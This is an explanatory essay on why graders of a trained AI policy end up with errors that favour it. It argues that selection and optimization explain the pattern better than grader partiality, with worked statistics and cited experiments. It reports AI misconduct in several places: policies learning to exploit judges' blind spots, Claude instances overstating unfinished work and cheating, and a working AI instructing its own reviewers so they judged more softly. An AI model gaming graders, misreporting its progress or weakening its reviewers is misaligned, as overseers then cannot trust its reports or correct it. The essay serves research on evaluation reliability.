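# Grader errors that favor a trained policy: selection or partiality?

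## Two explanations for a grader that seems to take the policy's side

Developers often improve an AI model, called the policy, by scoring its outputs and rewarding the ones that score well. The grader that assigns the scores can be a program that runs tests, a person, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Every grader makes mistakes. After long optimization against one grader, the mistakes that remain tend to favor the policy, so someone reading the grades could reasonably suspect that the grader is on the policy's side. One possible explanation is selection, because optimization picks outputs for their high grades, and some outputs have high grades only because the grader was wrong. Another is partiality, where the grader responds to who wrote an output or who gains from the verdict.

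Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced a strong version of the pattern on grade-school math problems. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered the problems with little room to reason and also served as the judge. The prompt described the judge as a strict grader and asked it to solve each problem independently, without an answer key, and to give a score with a written explanation each time. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% after two rounds of training toward answers the judge accepted. The share of answers that were correct stayed near 20%.

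The judge and the policy began as one model, which suggests favoritism, but judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Acceptance rose from 48% to 57% for Llama and from 76% to 92% for Gemma. Zhou also held the untrained judge fixed and changed only the answers, on a smaller set of 128 problems, and its acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 65% to 89%, so the rise came from the answers. These numbers don't show whether some of the original 65% was favoritism.

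Ryan Greenblatt describes something similar from everyday work in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, hard-to-check projects and had separate instances review the results. The write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that unfinished work was done, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Ratings tracked real progress poorly, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better. Greenblatt blames gullible reviewers and overselling in the write-ups, and he doesn't accuse the reviewers of partiality. Two of his asides fit selection rather well. Reviewers seemed to have somewhat worse judgment about a project when the system running it had already been using reviews to decide what to work on, and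 cheating seemed more common when he used methods such as generating several attempts and keeping the best. These are one person's impressions. He gives no approval rates, and he also says that reviewers often catch the overselling.

He also notes that when the working AI launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to much softer reviews. In those cases the policy has altered the grader, so a lenient verdict is weak evidence of how the grader would have judged without those instructions. The cleaner experiments prevent this by using a frozen grader, whose weights, prompt and acceptance threshold do not change while the policy is optimized.

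### How a grade becomes a reward

Developers don't need a language model to grade work that a program can check, such as many math and coding tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they still use one. Programs cannot score writing quality or open-ended research, and people cannot promptly read a task attempt that runs to millions of tokens. A language model can quickly return a verdict on any attempt.

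In reinforcement learning, that verdict becomes a numerical reward. For short factual questions, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, gave a reward of 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it, and 0.5 if the policy said "I don't know". A common training method has the policy answer the same question several times, compares each reward with the group's average, and adjusts the policy's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Over hundreds of steps, the policy drifts toward whatever the grader rewards, since correctness affects training only through the grader's verdict.

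Best-of-n selection applies the same pressure without any training. The policy produces n outputs, the grader scores them all, and the user keeps the top one. Zhou tried this with 16 candidate programs for each coding problem. The grader's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points with one candidate and by 59 points when the grader picked from 16. The share of chosen programs that worked went from 27% to 29%. The policy's weights did not change, so it cannot have learned anything about the grader.

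A grader can err by rejecting a correct output or by accepting a wrong one. The second error is a false acceptance, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts (many papers call this the "false-positive rate"). *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a problem about three children drawing pictures. The policy correctly calculated that the children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model several times larger than the policy, accepted the answer.

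A wrong rejection occurs when the grader rejects a correct output. Simple string matching can produce many of these errors. In a test in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, often because of paraphrase, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. One-sided errors can therefore arise without optimization, and here they disadvantaged the answerer. The two kinds of error may affect training differently. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that false acceptances can reinforce bad outputs, whereas wrong rejections can slow learning but do not reward failures, though it did not measure either effect.

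Counting any of these errors requires a gold check, an independent test of correctness that the policy is not trained against. Zhou used an answer key that never appeared in a prompt or a reward. For code, the gold check is usually a separate set of unit tests, which have faults too. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on a benchmark with about three tests per task and used roughly a hundred extra tests per task as the check. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, an audit confirmed only 48% as wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid test input or a timeout. Counting all 2,821 as false acceptances would have roughly doubled the grader's apparent errors.

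### Four sources of error

Some errors are random noise that can change each time an answer is graded. A language-model judge that samples its words at random may accept an answer once and reject the identical answer the next time. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, had GPT-4o grade one trained model's answers five times, on two sets of 150 questions, and 95–97% of the answers received the same grade every time. This noise explains the other 3–5%. It tends to average out over a long training run, and Zhang cites work in which randomly flipping up to 15% of verdicts did little damage.

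A grader's error can also be repeatable without being part of a pattern. The grader misjudges a particular output every time, but that mistake doesn't help predict how it will judge any other output. Real graders seldom show this kind of error in isolation, so Yue and Vance built one that does. Their program puts each question and answer through a hash, a function that gives random-looking but repeatable values, and rewards a wrong answer whenever the value falls in a fixed 35% of the range. Regrading will never expose such an error, because the verdict never changes.

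A blind spot is a stable pattern in which the grader misjudges a whole kind of output, whoever wrote it. It can hurt the policy as easily as help it. The judges that Yue and Vance studied doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia far more than correct answers about the capitals of present-day states. Blind spots that make a grader too lenient often concern presentation. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favors responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

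Su's judge gave formatted answers scores that were too high. To test this, Su took answers from several models, had GPT-4o add headers and bullet points without changing the underlying answer, and had GPT-4o grade them again. The untrained model's score on one benchmark rose from 5% to 17%, and other models that had never learned the formatting trick gained similarly. GPT-4o was grading text it had rewritten, so it might have favored its own writing. Su repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model doing the rewriting, and the gains were at least as large, which eases that concern. A count of how many rewritten answers contained the correct answer would help more, because a capable rewriter might have added a fact or two, but the post doesn't give one.

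Partiality means that the grader's verdict on the same text changes depending on who wrote it or who benefits from it. Let p(x, a) be the probability that the grader accepts text x when a is its author or the party that gains if it passes. The grader is partial if p(x, a) differs from p(x, b) for the same x and two different parties a and b. Zhang summarizes an example from a 2026 study by Khullar and colleagues, in which AI monitors judged actions more leniently when the layout of the conversation implied that the monitor itself had taken them. Explicitly stating authorship did not have that effect on its own.

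This definition does not require the grader to want anything, and it covers harshness toward a party as well as leniency. Some readers will dislike how it classifies a grader's preference for its own style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that strong reward models have biases toward the styles of particular models. If a grader prefers its own style but would give the same score to a stranger's text in that style, the definition counts this as a blind spot. The policy benefits either way, but the preference is for features of the text, which any other policy could pick up.

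### Balanced errors, one-sided results

The case for selection depends on the claim that a grader's errors can be balanced on ordinary outputs and still all favor the policy on optimized outputs. "Balanced" means that false acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancel. The extreme case needs no experiment, because if only accepted outputs survive, every error among them is a false acceptance, however balanced the errors were over the whole pool.

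Zhou's judge illustrates the claim poorly because it was lenient from the start, so Su's is a better example. Su trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as the judge, and GPT-4o had the reference answer to compare against during training. On 150 questions from a benchmark not used in training, with a crude text match against the reference answer as the gold check, Su's percentages correspond to the following counts.

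| Policy | Answers accepted | False acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| After training | 47 | 40 | 3 |

Before training, the judge's few errors mostly went against the model. Afterwards, 40 out of 43 favored it. A text match will miscount some answers, and the "before" numbers are so small that they show only that there was no visible lean toward the policy. The reversal also appeared in only one of the 16 training runs in Su's sweep. Still, it is far too big to be a counting problem, and the reformatting test offers an explanation that doesn't depend on who wrote the answers. The trained model had started using headers, bullets and "Key context" sections, and GPT-4o over-rewarded that style in other models' answers as well.

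Judged by error rates alone, GPT-4o was far more lenient toward the trained model than toward the untrained one. This is called differential error, which means that the grader's error rate differs between systems among outputs of equal correctness. Partiality would produce differential error, but here a blind spot and optimization seem to have been enough to produce it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. If they are right, we should expect differential error in favor of the trained policy by default, so its presence alone is weak evidence of partiality.

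A one-sided pattern that comes from choosing outputs for their grades is a selection artifact. Calling it an artifact means the grader isn't partial, but the false acceptances are still real, and so is any blind spot that produced them. Zhou's judge was accepting 65% of wrong answers before any training. The search method in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* finds biases in a reward model's preferences before anyone has optimized a policy against it, which would be impossible if optimization created them. An impartial grader can still be inaccurate, and the next policy trained against it may well find the same weakness.

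Su treated the problem as a fault in the grader and replaced its long prompt, which was full of worked examples, with a five-line prompt telling it to judge only whether two answers mean the same thing. Su has since trained many more models and has not seen the problem again. That is encouraging, but 15 of the original 16 runs showed no problem under the old prompt either.

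## How choosing by grade makes balanced errors one-sided

A grader whose errors are perfectly balanced will still look generous on outputs that someone picked for their high grades, so a reversal like the one in Su's experiment doesn't require a particular weakness, such as overrating headers and bullet points. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how generous the grader will look.

### The best of n scores

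Suppose a grader gives numerical scores, and every output has a true quality that nobody observes directly. The grade is the quality plus an error:

grade = quality + error

Suppose quality and error each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and are independent, so an output's quality doesn't help predict which way the grader will misjudge it. The errors are then balanced, since half are positive, half are negative, and they average zero among good and bad outputs alike.

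Now apply best-of-n selection. To find the expected error of the winner, start with a single output whose grade is known. If it scored 2, it may be good, or the grader may have overrated it, and most likely both are partly true. With normal distributions, quality and error share the grade in proportion to their variances (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, and measures how widely something spreads):

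expected error, given the grade = grade × error variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

If quality and error have equal variances, half of any grade is error on average, so an output that scored 2 has an expected quality of 1. The same rule applies to negative grades, so the grader has probably underrated an output that scored −2.

The other ingredient is how high the winning grade tends to be. Write κ(n) for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning grade then averages κ(n) times the standard deviation of the grades. Since the variance of the grades is the sum of the two variances, combining the two results gives

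expected error of the winner = κ(n) × error variance ÷ standard deviation of the grade

With both variances set to 1, the standard deviation of the grade is √2, or about 1.41, and the formula gives these values:

| n | κ(n) | Winner's average grade | Winner's average quality | Winner's average error | Chance that the grader overrated the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
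| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 94% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 99% |

When the variances are equal, the chance that the grader overrated an output equals the fraction of all grades below its grade. For the highest-graded of n outputs, that fraction averages n/(n + 1), which is the rule the last column follows. With 16 candidates, the grader underrated only about one winner in 17. The user still gains from choosing this way, because the winner's quality rises too, though only half as much as the grades suggest.

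Suppose the grader were also partial and added a fixed bonus to everything this policy wrote. Every candidate would get the bonus, so it would not affect which one won, and it would raise the winner's grade by the same amount at every n. The error from selection is zero when n is 1 and grows with n, so selection can't explain an overstatement at n = 1. Partiality could explain it, but so could the grader overrating a style that runs through all of the policy's outputs.

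### Accepting and rejecting

Many graders only accept or reject answers. Such a grader might accept 10 out of 100 kinds of wrong answer and reject 10 out of 100 kinds of right answer. If a policy spreads its answers evenly over all 200 kinds, the grader will accept 10% of its wrong answers and reject 10% of its right ones.

Training then moves the policy entirely to the kinds of answer that the grader accepts, which are 90 right kinds and 10 wrong ones. The grader now accepts every wrong answer the policy gives, so the false acceptance rate is 100%, and it rejects none of the right answers, so the wrong rejection rate is 0%. The grader would still give each of the 200 kinds the same verdict as before.

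The policy improved a lot, from 50% right answers to 90%, though someone who saw only those two rates would conclude that the grader had become far more lenient toward it. The false acceptance rate rose because it is a share of the wrong answers, and training removed most of the wrong answers that the grader could catch. A weaker policy that began with 20% right answers would end at 69% after the same kind of shift. Zhou's math policy did not improve in this way, because its judge was so lenient from the start that the policy could gain acceptances without getting more answers right.

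Best-of-n selection produces the same pattern more gradually. Here the policy stays spread evenly over the 200 kinds. We draw n answers from it and keep one that the grader accepts, choosing at random if it accepts several or none.

| n | Kept answers that are right | False acceptance rate | Wrong rejection rate | All grader errors, as a share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
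| 2 | 70% | 25% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 4 | 85% | 62.5% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 8 | 90% | 97% | 0.04% | 10% |

The last column is the same in every row because the grader is wrong about 10 of the 100 kinds of answer it accepts and 10 of the 100 kinds it rejects, so it is wrong about 10% of the kept answers whichever group they come from. Selection changes only the direction of the mistakes. At n = 1 there is one wrong acceptance for every wrong rejection, and at n = 8 there are 255. An audit that measured only how often the grader agreed with an answer key would show no change.

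### Why more candidates stop helping

In the table, the share of right answers levels off at 90%. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). Their main subject is process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, but the theorem covers any grader that accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of the policy's outputs that are right and α the false acceptance rate. If the grader never rejects a right output, then as n grows, the chance that best-of-n picks a right one approaches

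p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × α)

With enough candidates, the grader will almost certainly accept at least one. The chosen output is then a random draw from the accepted ones, so it is right as often as accepted outputs are in general. Drawing more candidates produces more accepted outputs, with the same mix of right and wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 69% for Qwen-PRM-7B, an open process reward model, on a benchmark of reasoning steps. Their measurement covers single steps, but suppose a grader accepted whole wrong answers at the same rate. If the policy were right 20% of the time, best-of-n accuracy could not exceed 26.5%, however many candidates it chose from. Their retraining method cut the false acceptance rate to 47%, which would raise that limit to about 35%.

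Wrong rejections have a different effect when they are the grader's only errors, because the user needs just one right answer to be accepted. With a policy that is right 20% of the time and a perfect grader, 16 candidates include at least one accepted right answer 97% of the time. If the grader rejects half of all right answers, the figure falls to 81%, but using 32 candidates brings it back to 97%.

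Agrawal and colleagues conclude that wrong rejections merely delay convergence while false acceptances cap performance. That is a bit too kind to wrong rejections. The theorem treats each error alone, and most graders make both. Their own proof contains the combined formula, in which β is the wrong rejection rate:

p × (1 − β) ÷ (p × (1 − β) + (1 − p) × α)

If a grader accepts any wrong answers, rejecting right ones also lowers the ceiling, because right answers then make up a smaller share of those accepted. If the grader with the 69% rate also rejected half of all right answers, best-of-n would approach 15%, below the 20% the user would get by picking at random. Best-of-n falls below random picking in this way whenever a grader accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

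The theorem also applies to one question at a time, and averaging over many questions can make best-of-n look more promising than it is. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If the policy is right 20% of the time on every question, the ceiling is 71%. If it is right 40% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest, the average is still 20%, but the ceiling drops to 43% because selection can't help when every candidate is wrong. This may be one reason best-of-16 selection barely raised the share of working programs in Zhou's coding test.

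### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts face the same problem when they estimate the value of several options, such as investment projects, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who take that estimate at face value should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The result holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's. The best option's estimate is correct on average, and its true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. So, on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

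In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. Real differences between the options reduce this expected disappointment, because a lucky error is less likely to decide the winner. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.21 when they are 2 apart. Those figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation, which made the curse appear to fade much faster than it does.

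A large overstatement does not necessarily mean a bad choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the overstatement from regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the truly best option. With three worthless options, the overstatement is 0.85 but the regret is zero, because no option was better. In the best-of-16 example above, the winner's quality averages 1.25 and the best quality among the 16 averages 1.77, so the average regret is 0.52, less than half of the overstatement.

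The standard remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate toward a prior expectation of how good the options generally are. (*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post with the same name as the article, mentions an overlapping paper from a year after the article that used the same approach.) In the best-of-n example, the adjustment halves every grade. This removes the expected overestimate but doesn't change the ranking, so the same output wins.

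### Loops that keep whatever scores better

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score better on a small test. In the main experiments, small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions at a time. The loop tested all four on the same questions as the current version and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The grader was just a list of questions with known answers.

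Their formula for how far the best of K versions overstates its gain is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ(K) + average shared error

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, excluding any error common to all the versions, and h² is the share of the variance σ² that comes from real differences. The first term is the same quantity as the winner's expected error in the best-of-n example. The second term covers error that affects every version equally, such as when the questions happen to be ones that the current instructions handle badly. Like a fixed bonus for the author, this shared error cannot affect which version wins, and it averages zero on fresh questions.

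Keeping a change only if its measured gain is positive adds further bias. If a proposed change does harm equal to one standard deviation of the measurement noise, the noise makes it look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation, even though the change lowers true performance by a full standard deviation. If every proposal is like this and each round uses fresh questions, performance drifts downward even though every accepted change has a positive measured gain.

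Hu and Tang checked the model against 600 questions that the loops never used to choose anything. They looked at changes accepted in the first round, before any question had influenced an earlier choice. With 16 test questions, the measured gains from those changes were too high by 9.1 percentage points on average, close to the predicted 9.0. The average excess was 3.2 points with 64 questions, against a predicted 3.8, and 0.1 with 256 questions, against a predicted 1.3. The agreement is good on average but poor in some individual settings. On one task with 16 questions, the predicted excess was 7.0 points and the actual excess was 12.9.

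The formula doesn't describe later rounds that reuse the same questions, but the overstatement persists in them. In a pre-registered study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on a reused set of 16 questions than on separate questions. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Partiality can't explain these gaps, because a fixed list of questions is the same no matter who wrote the instructions.

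### Accurate on average, wrong about the winner

Even a careful validation that finds few errors on a large sample of ordinary outputs isn't enough to rule out one-sided errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows why. It studies a common practice in which analysts fit a model to past data, use it to choose the best action, and then use a model of the same kind to predict how well that action will work.

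Their simplest example has one dial, which runs from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises steadily as the dial turns up, peaks just before the end, and then falls to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data from all settings fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 0.99, the line fits very well, with a typical error (the root-mean-square error) of under 6% of the best possible outcome. But the line is highest at 1, so the analyst picks that setting, where the predicted outcome is 99.5% of the best possible and the true outcome is zero.

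Almost all of the model's error sits in the last hundredth of the dial, where there was too little data to bend the line. Random settings rarely land there, but an optimizer goes straight to it. Bastani and colleagues express the general point in a formula that carries over easily to graders. Translated, it is

average overstatement = the grader's error, averaged over the outputs that the policy now produces

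The grader's average error can change even if its error on each output stays fixed, because the policy changes which outputs are averaged. A validation sample gives the average over outputs from before that change.

Fitting a second model to separate data and using it to evaluate doesn't help either, since in the dial example the second model would be the same straight line. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) describes the optimizer's curse as closely related to overfitting, where a model does better on the data used to build it than on new data. Separate data removes the part of the curse that comes from chance features of one sample, but not an error that any sample would produce. This suggests some caution about using a second grader of similar design to check the first.

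Bastani and colleagues then simulated a realistic case, the matching of refugees to cities, in which by design no way of matching could beat random assignment. The usual method still gave an estimate of around 60% for the gain in employment. Published estimates for real matching schemes run from 22% to 75%, so the usual method could produce estimates of that size when there was no gain. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are zero, and one of the research groups behind the published estimates has since produced new ones that don't rely on such a model.

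### When the effect disappears or grows

Selection can only magnify errors that exist among the available outputs. A perfect grader has an error variance of zero, so the formula for the winner's error gives zero at every n. In the accept-or-reject case, a grader with no false acceptances has a ceiling of 100%.

Grading the winner again removes, on average, any inflation caused by noise that the grader redraws each time. In the best-of-16 example, the winner's first grade averages 2.50. If all of the error is fresh noise, its second grade averages 1.25, which is its true average quality. The grade drops because the user picked the winner for its high first grade, not because the grader changed. If half of the error variance is fresh noise and half is repeatable, the second grade averages about 1.87. If all of it is repeatable, as with Yue and Vance's hash-based grader, the second grade still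 averages 2.50.

The errors in Hu and Tang's loops are mostly repeatable, because the same instructions will tend to score too high again on the same 16 questions. New questions help with such errors. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

The shape of the error distribution matters as well as its variance. Suppose the grader is usually exact but overrates 1% of outputs by 7.07 and underrates another 1% by the same amount. The errors are still balanced, and their variance is still 1.

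| n | Winner's average error, bell-curve errors | Winner's average error, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 4.48 |

With few candidates, the rare errors seldom appear, and the grader looks better than the bell-curve formula predicts. With 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wildly overrated, and that output nearly always wins. As a result, the winner's average quality falls from about 1.5 with 16 candidates to about 1.1 with 100. Researchers see this kind of decline in practice and call it reward overoptimization. A short trial with a handful of candidates could easily miss this weakness.

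### Ratings shopping

Outside AI, people had good reason to suspect credit rating agencies of favoring their customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high ratings to complicated securities that later did badly, and the companies that issued those securities paid for the ratings.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, built a model in which honest rating agencies each give an unbiased forecast of an asset's worth. The issuer sees several forecasts and may publish only the most favorable, which is too high on average for the same reason as the winning grade in best-of-n selection. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the better of two ratings is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, and the best of three by 0.85, as with Smith and Winkler's three worthless options. Unlike best-of-n, which selects among outputs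 scored by one grader, the issuer selects among several graders' ratings of one asset.

A single language-model judge whose verdicts vary at random can produce a similar effect. If it accepts a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, someone who submits that answer until it is accepted, up to ten times, will succeed about 65% of the time.

The model also offers an explanation for why inflated ratings were not an obvious problem for most of the time since issuers began paying for ratings in the 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the change to asset complexity. For a simple asset, the agencies reach nearly identical forecasts, so the issuer gains little from shopping and does better to publish every rating, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Forecasts for a complex asset vary more, and beyond some point the issuer earns more by hiding the lower ratings. An issuer who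 shops may prefer to make the next asset more complex, to get a wider range of ratings to pick from.

Skreta and Veldkamp cite evidence that fits this explanation in a plain-language account for CEPR, a network of economists. Complex bundles of debt defaulted significantly more often than simple corporate bonds with identical ratings. The same evidence also fits agencies being partial to their customers, because complexity leaves room for judgment, which an agency can use to please a customer. Skreta and Veldkamp accept this, and think that honest mistakes, conflicts of interest and shopping all probably played a part. They expect that a reform aimed only at shopping or only at conflicts of interest would probably fail, because each can inflate ratings without the other.

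## A grader that cannot have a motive, and which of its errors spread

A rating agency has customers to please, so its mistakes always leave room for suspicion. Yue and Vance trained language models against their hash-based grader, a program that accepts a fixed but random-looking 35% of wrong answers. Its mistakes leave no room for that suspicion, because the program has no information about who wrote the answer or who gains from the verdict.

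After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of its policy's wrong answers to the training questions. On questions the policy had not trained on, it accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance.

Someone who saw only the training grades would think the grader was more than twice as lenient toward this policy as toward anyone else. Most experiments of this kind can't fully rule out real favoritism. Zhou's judge, for example, began as the same model as the policy. Here the partiality is exactly zero, because the program doesn't take the author as an input, so p(x, a) equals p(x, b) for every text and every pair of authors. Selection produced the whole gap of nearly 50 points.

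### How a policy finds errors that have no pattern

The hash grader was one of many that Yue and Vance used in 814 training runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run had 750 short factual questions for training and about as many others for testing. The policy could answer in a few words or say "I don't know". Since "I don't know" earned half the reward of an accepted answer, answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each training question came up about five times, and the policy sampled eight answers each time.

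Suppose the policy doesn't know an answer and spreads its guesses over four wrong ones. The hash accepts each with a probability of 35%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82%. An accepted guess earns 1 and a rejected guess earns 0, so training makes accepted guesses more common. If the hash accepts none of them, "I don't know" earns the most, and training makes that response more common instead. The question then drops out of the count of wrong answers, which raises the false acceptance rate further.

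Yue and Vance could trace this directly because they knew which wrong answers each run's hash accepted. They looked at wrong answers that the untrained policy had given in 2 to 7 of 32 samples. Such an answer became the policy's final answer 26% of the time for Qwen and 21% for Llama if the hash accepted it, but only 0.5% of the time if the hash rejected it. They then sorted the same answers by the hash from a different run, which accepts a different 35%, and the difference almost disappeared (10.0% against 9.6% for Qwen, and 8.3% against 7.1% for Llama). The policy had learned which wrong answers its own grader happened to accept, so a second grader with the same error rate would not have seemed to favor it.

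Repetition seems to matter more than longer training. In separate runs with a language-model judge, Yue and Vance varied how often each question came up. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose 12 percentage points with the first repeat, and the total rise reached 24 to 28 points by the fifth encounter. A hundred extra training steps without extra repeats added 3 points for Qwen and nothing for Llama. This looks like memorizing particular answers, because a general skill at fooling the judge should have kept improving with more steps.

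The sparse unit tests in Zhang's coding experiment were something like a natural version of the hash grader, since they also accepted the same wrong programs every time. Training against them inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the policy's pass rate was only 0.20 points lower than that of a policy trained against the fuller tests. Unlike the hash grader's false acceptances, those of the sparse tests did not become more frequent over the 400 training steps, and untrained models were already writing the same wrong programs. So the tests were probably rewarding mistakes that the policy would have made anyway.

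### The same comparison with language-model judges

A language-model judge could in principle recognize the policy's writing, so testing it for partiality requires a stricter comparison. The judges in this experiment saw a question and a proposed answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Yue and Vance took the wrong answers that a policy had learned while training against one judge, and compared how often that judge and the other judges accepted them. The policy's own judge accepted them 34 percentage points more often than the others on training questions and 3 points more often on new questions.

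The same policy wrote both sets of answers, so if the judge were responding to the author, its leniency should have shown up on the new questions too. But at least 31 of the 34 points did not appear there. The remaining 3 points could be partiality, but a blind spot specific to that judge would explain them equally well.

This comparison would miss any favoritism that all the judges shared equally, because it subtracts whatever they have in common. When measured against graders that make random errors, about 26% of the effect carried over to new questions, instead of 9%. The form of the answer and the kind of question accounted for half to two thirds of the part that the judges shared. The rest is unexplained, though nothing in the data suggests that authorship accounts for it.

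Correct verdicts about single answers also failed to carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance trained policies with an answer key, with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, and with a judge that could see the reference answer. The graders' information added about one corrected answer per hundred on new questions. The policies were also no better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained policy when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed most. This makes sense because a reward can only reinforce answers the policy already gives, and the grader isn't there when a new question arrives.

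### Errors that carry over

Some grader errors carry over to new questions. To compare these errors, Yue and Vance divide each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| What the grader does | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects correct answers to a random half of the questions of every type | 4% |
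| Accepts wrong answers that other judges tend to reject | 9% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects most correct answers to eight types of question | 77–87% |

The most useful comparison is between the two graders that reject correct answers. Both use simple rules that ignore the author, and they differ mainly in whether the policy can tell from a question that the grader will probably reject its answer. Most of the effect carries over when the policy can tell, and little or none does when it can't, although the 4% is a rough estimate. The direction of the error seems to matter less. Yue and Vance tested whether wrong rejections carry over more than false acceptances because they are easier to predict from the question, and found no clear difference.

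The form of an answer carries over to new questions because the policy can use it on any question. One grader accepted wrong answers of five words or more 80% of the time, and the policies trained against it gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The most extreme case was a smaller Granite model trained without the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. In one of three runs, it answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. That sentence explains why the judge passed nearly everything the policy wrote, on questions new to both of them. The result looks like extreme partiality, but presumably any other model could have used the sentence too.

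In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested patterned errors using arithmetic problems that each appeared only once in training, which ruled out memorization. Their graders were programs with planted faults. One accepted any answer close enough to the correct value, and within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. When the program instead accepted wrong answers at random, the policy had nothing to exploit, so training was slower but ended at a similar level. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that the harm from an error depends less on how common it is than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

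### Twelve answers about former states

In the clearest example of an error that spreads, the grader was too harsh. At their default settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies rarely learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds until the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. A judge that strict must reject many answers it rates as probably correct. For example, the Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was about 98%.

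The higher thresholds most affected answers about the capitals of former states, because the judges were already less confident in those. Llama's training set contained twelve former-state capitals that it answered correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had answered correctly before, none of which had appeared in training. For example, it had answered "Rome" for the Roman Empire in all 32 samples before training, but declined to answer afterwards. It still gave the capitals of present-day states.

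To check that the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts and changed only those twelve by hand. With a more lenient version of the judge, which accepted as many answers as the answer key would, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. There were only three runs of each kind, but their results did not overlap (0%, 1% and 13%, against 79%, 93% and 100%). With the strict threshold, rejecting just four of the twelve raised Llama's refusals from 31% to 85% and Qwen's from 15% to 41%.

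Neither a list of verdicts nor a hash can have a motive. But the list's errors spread to new questions, because a policy can recognize when a question is about the capital of a former state.

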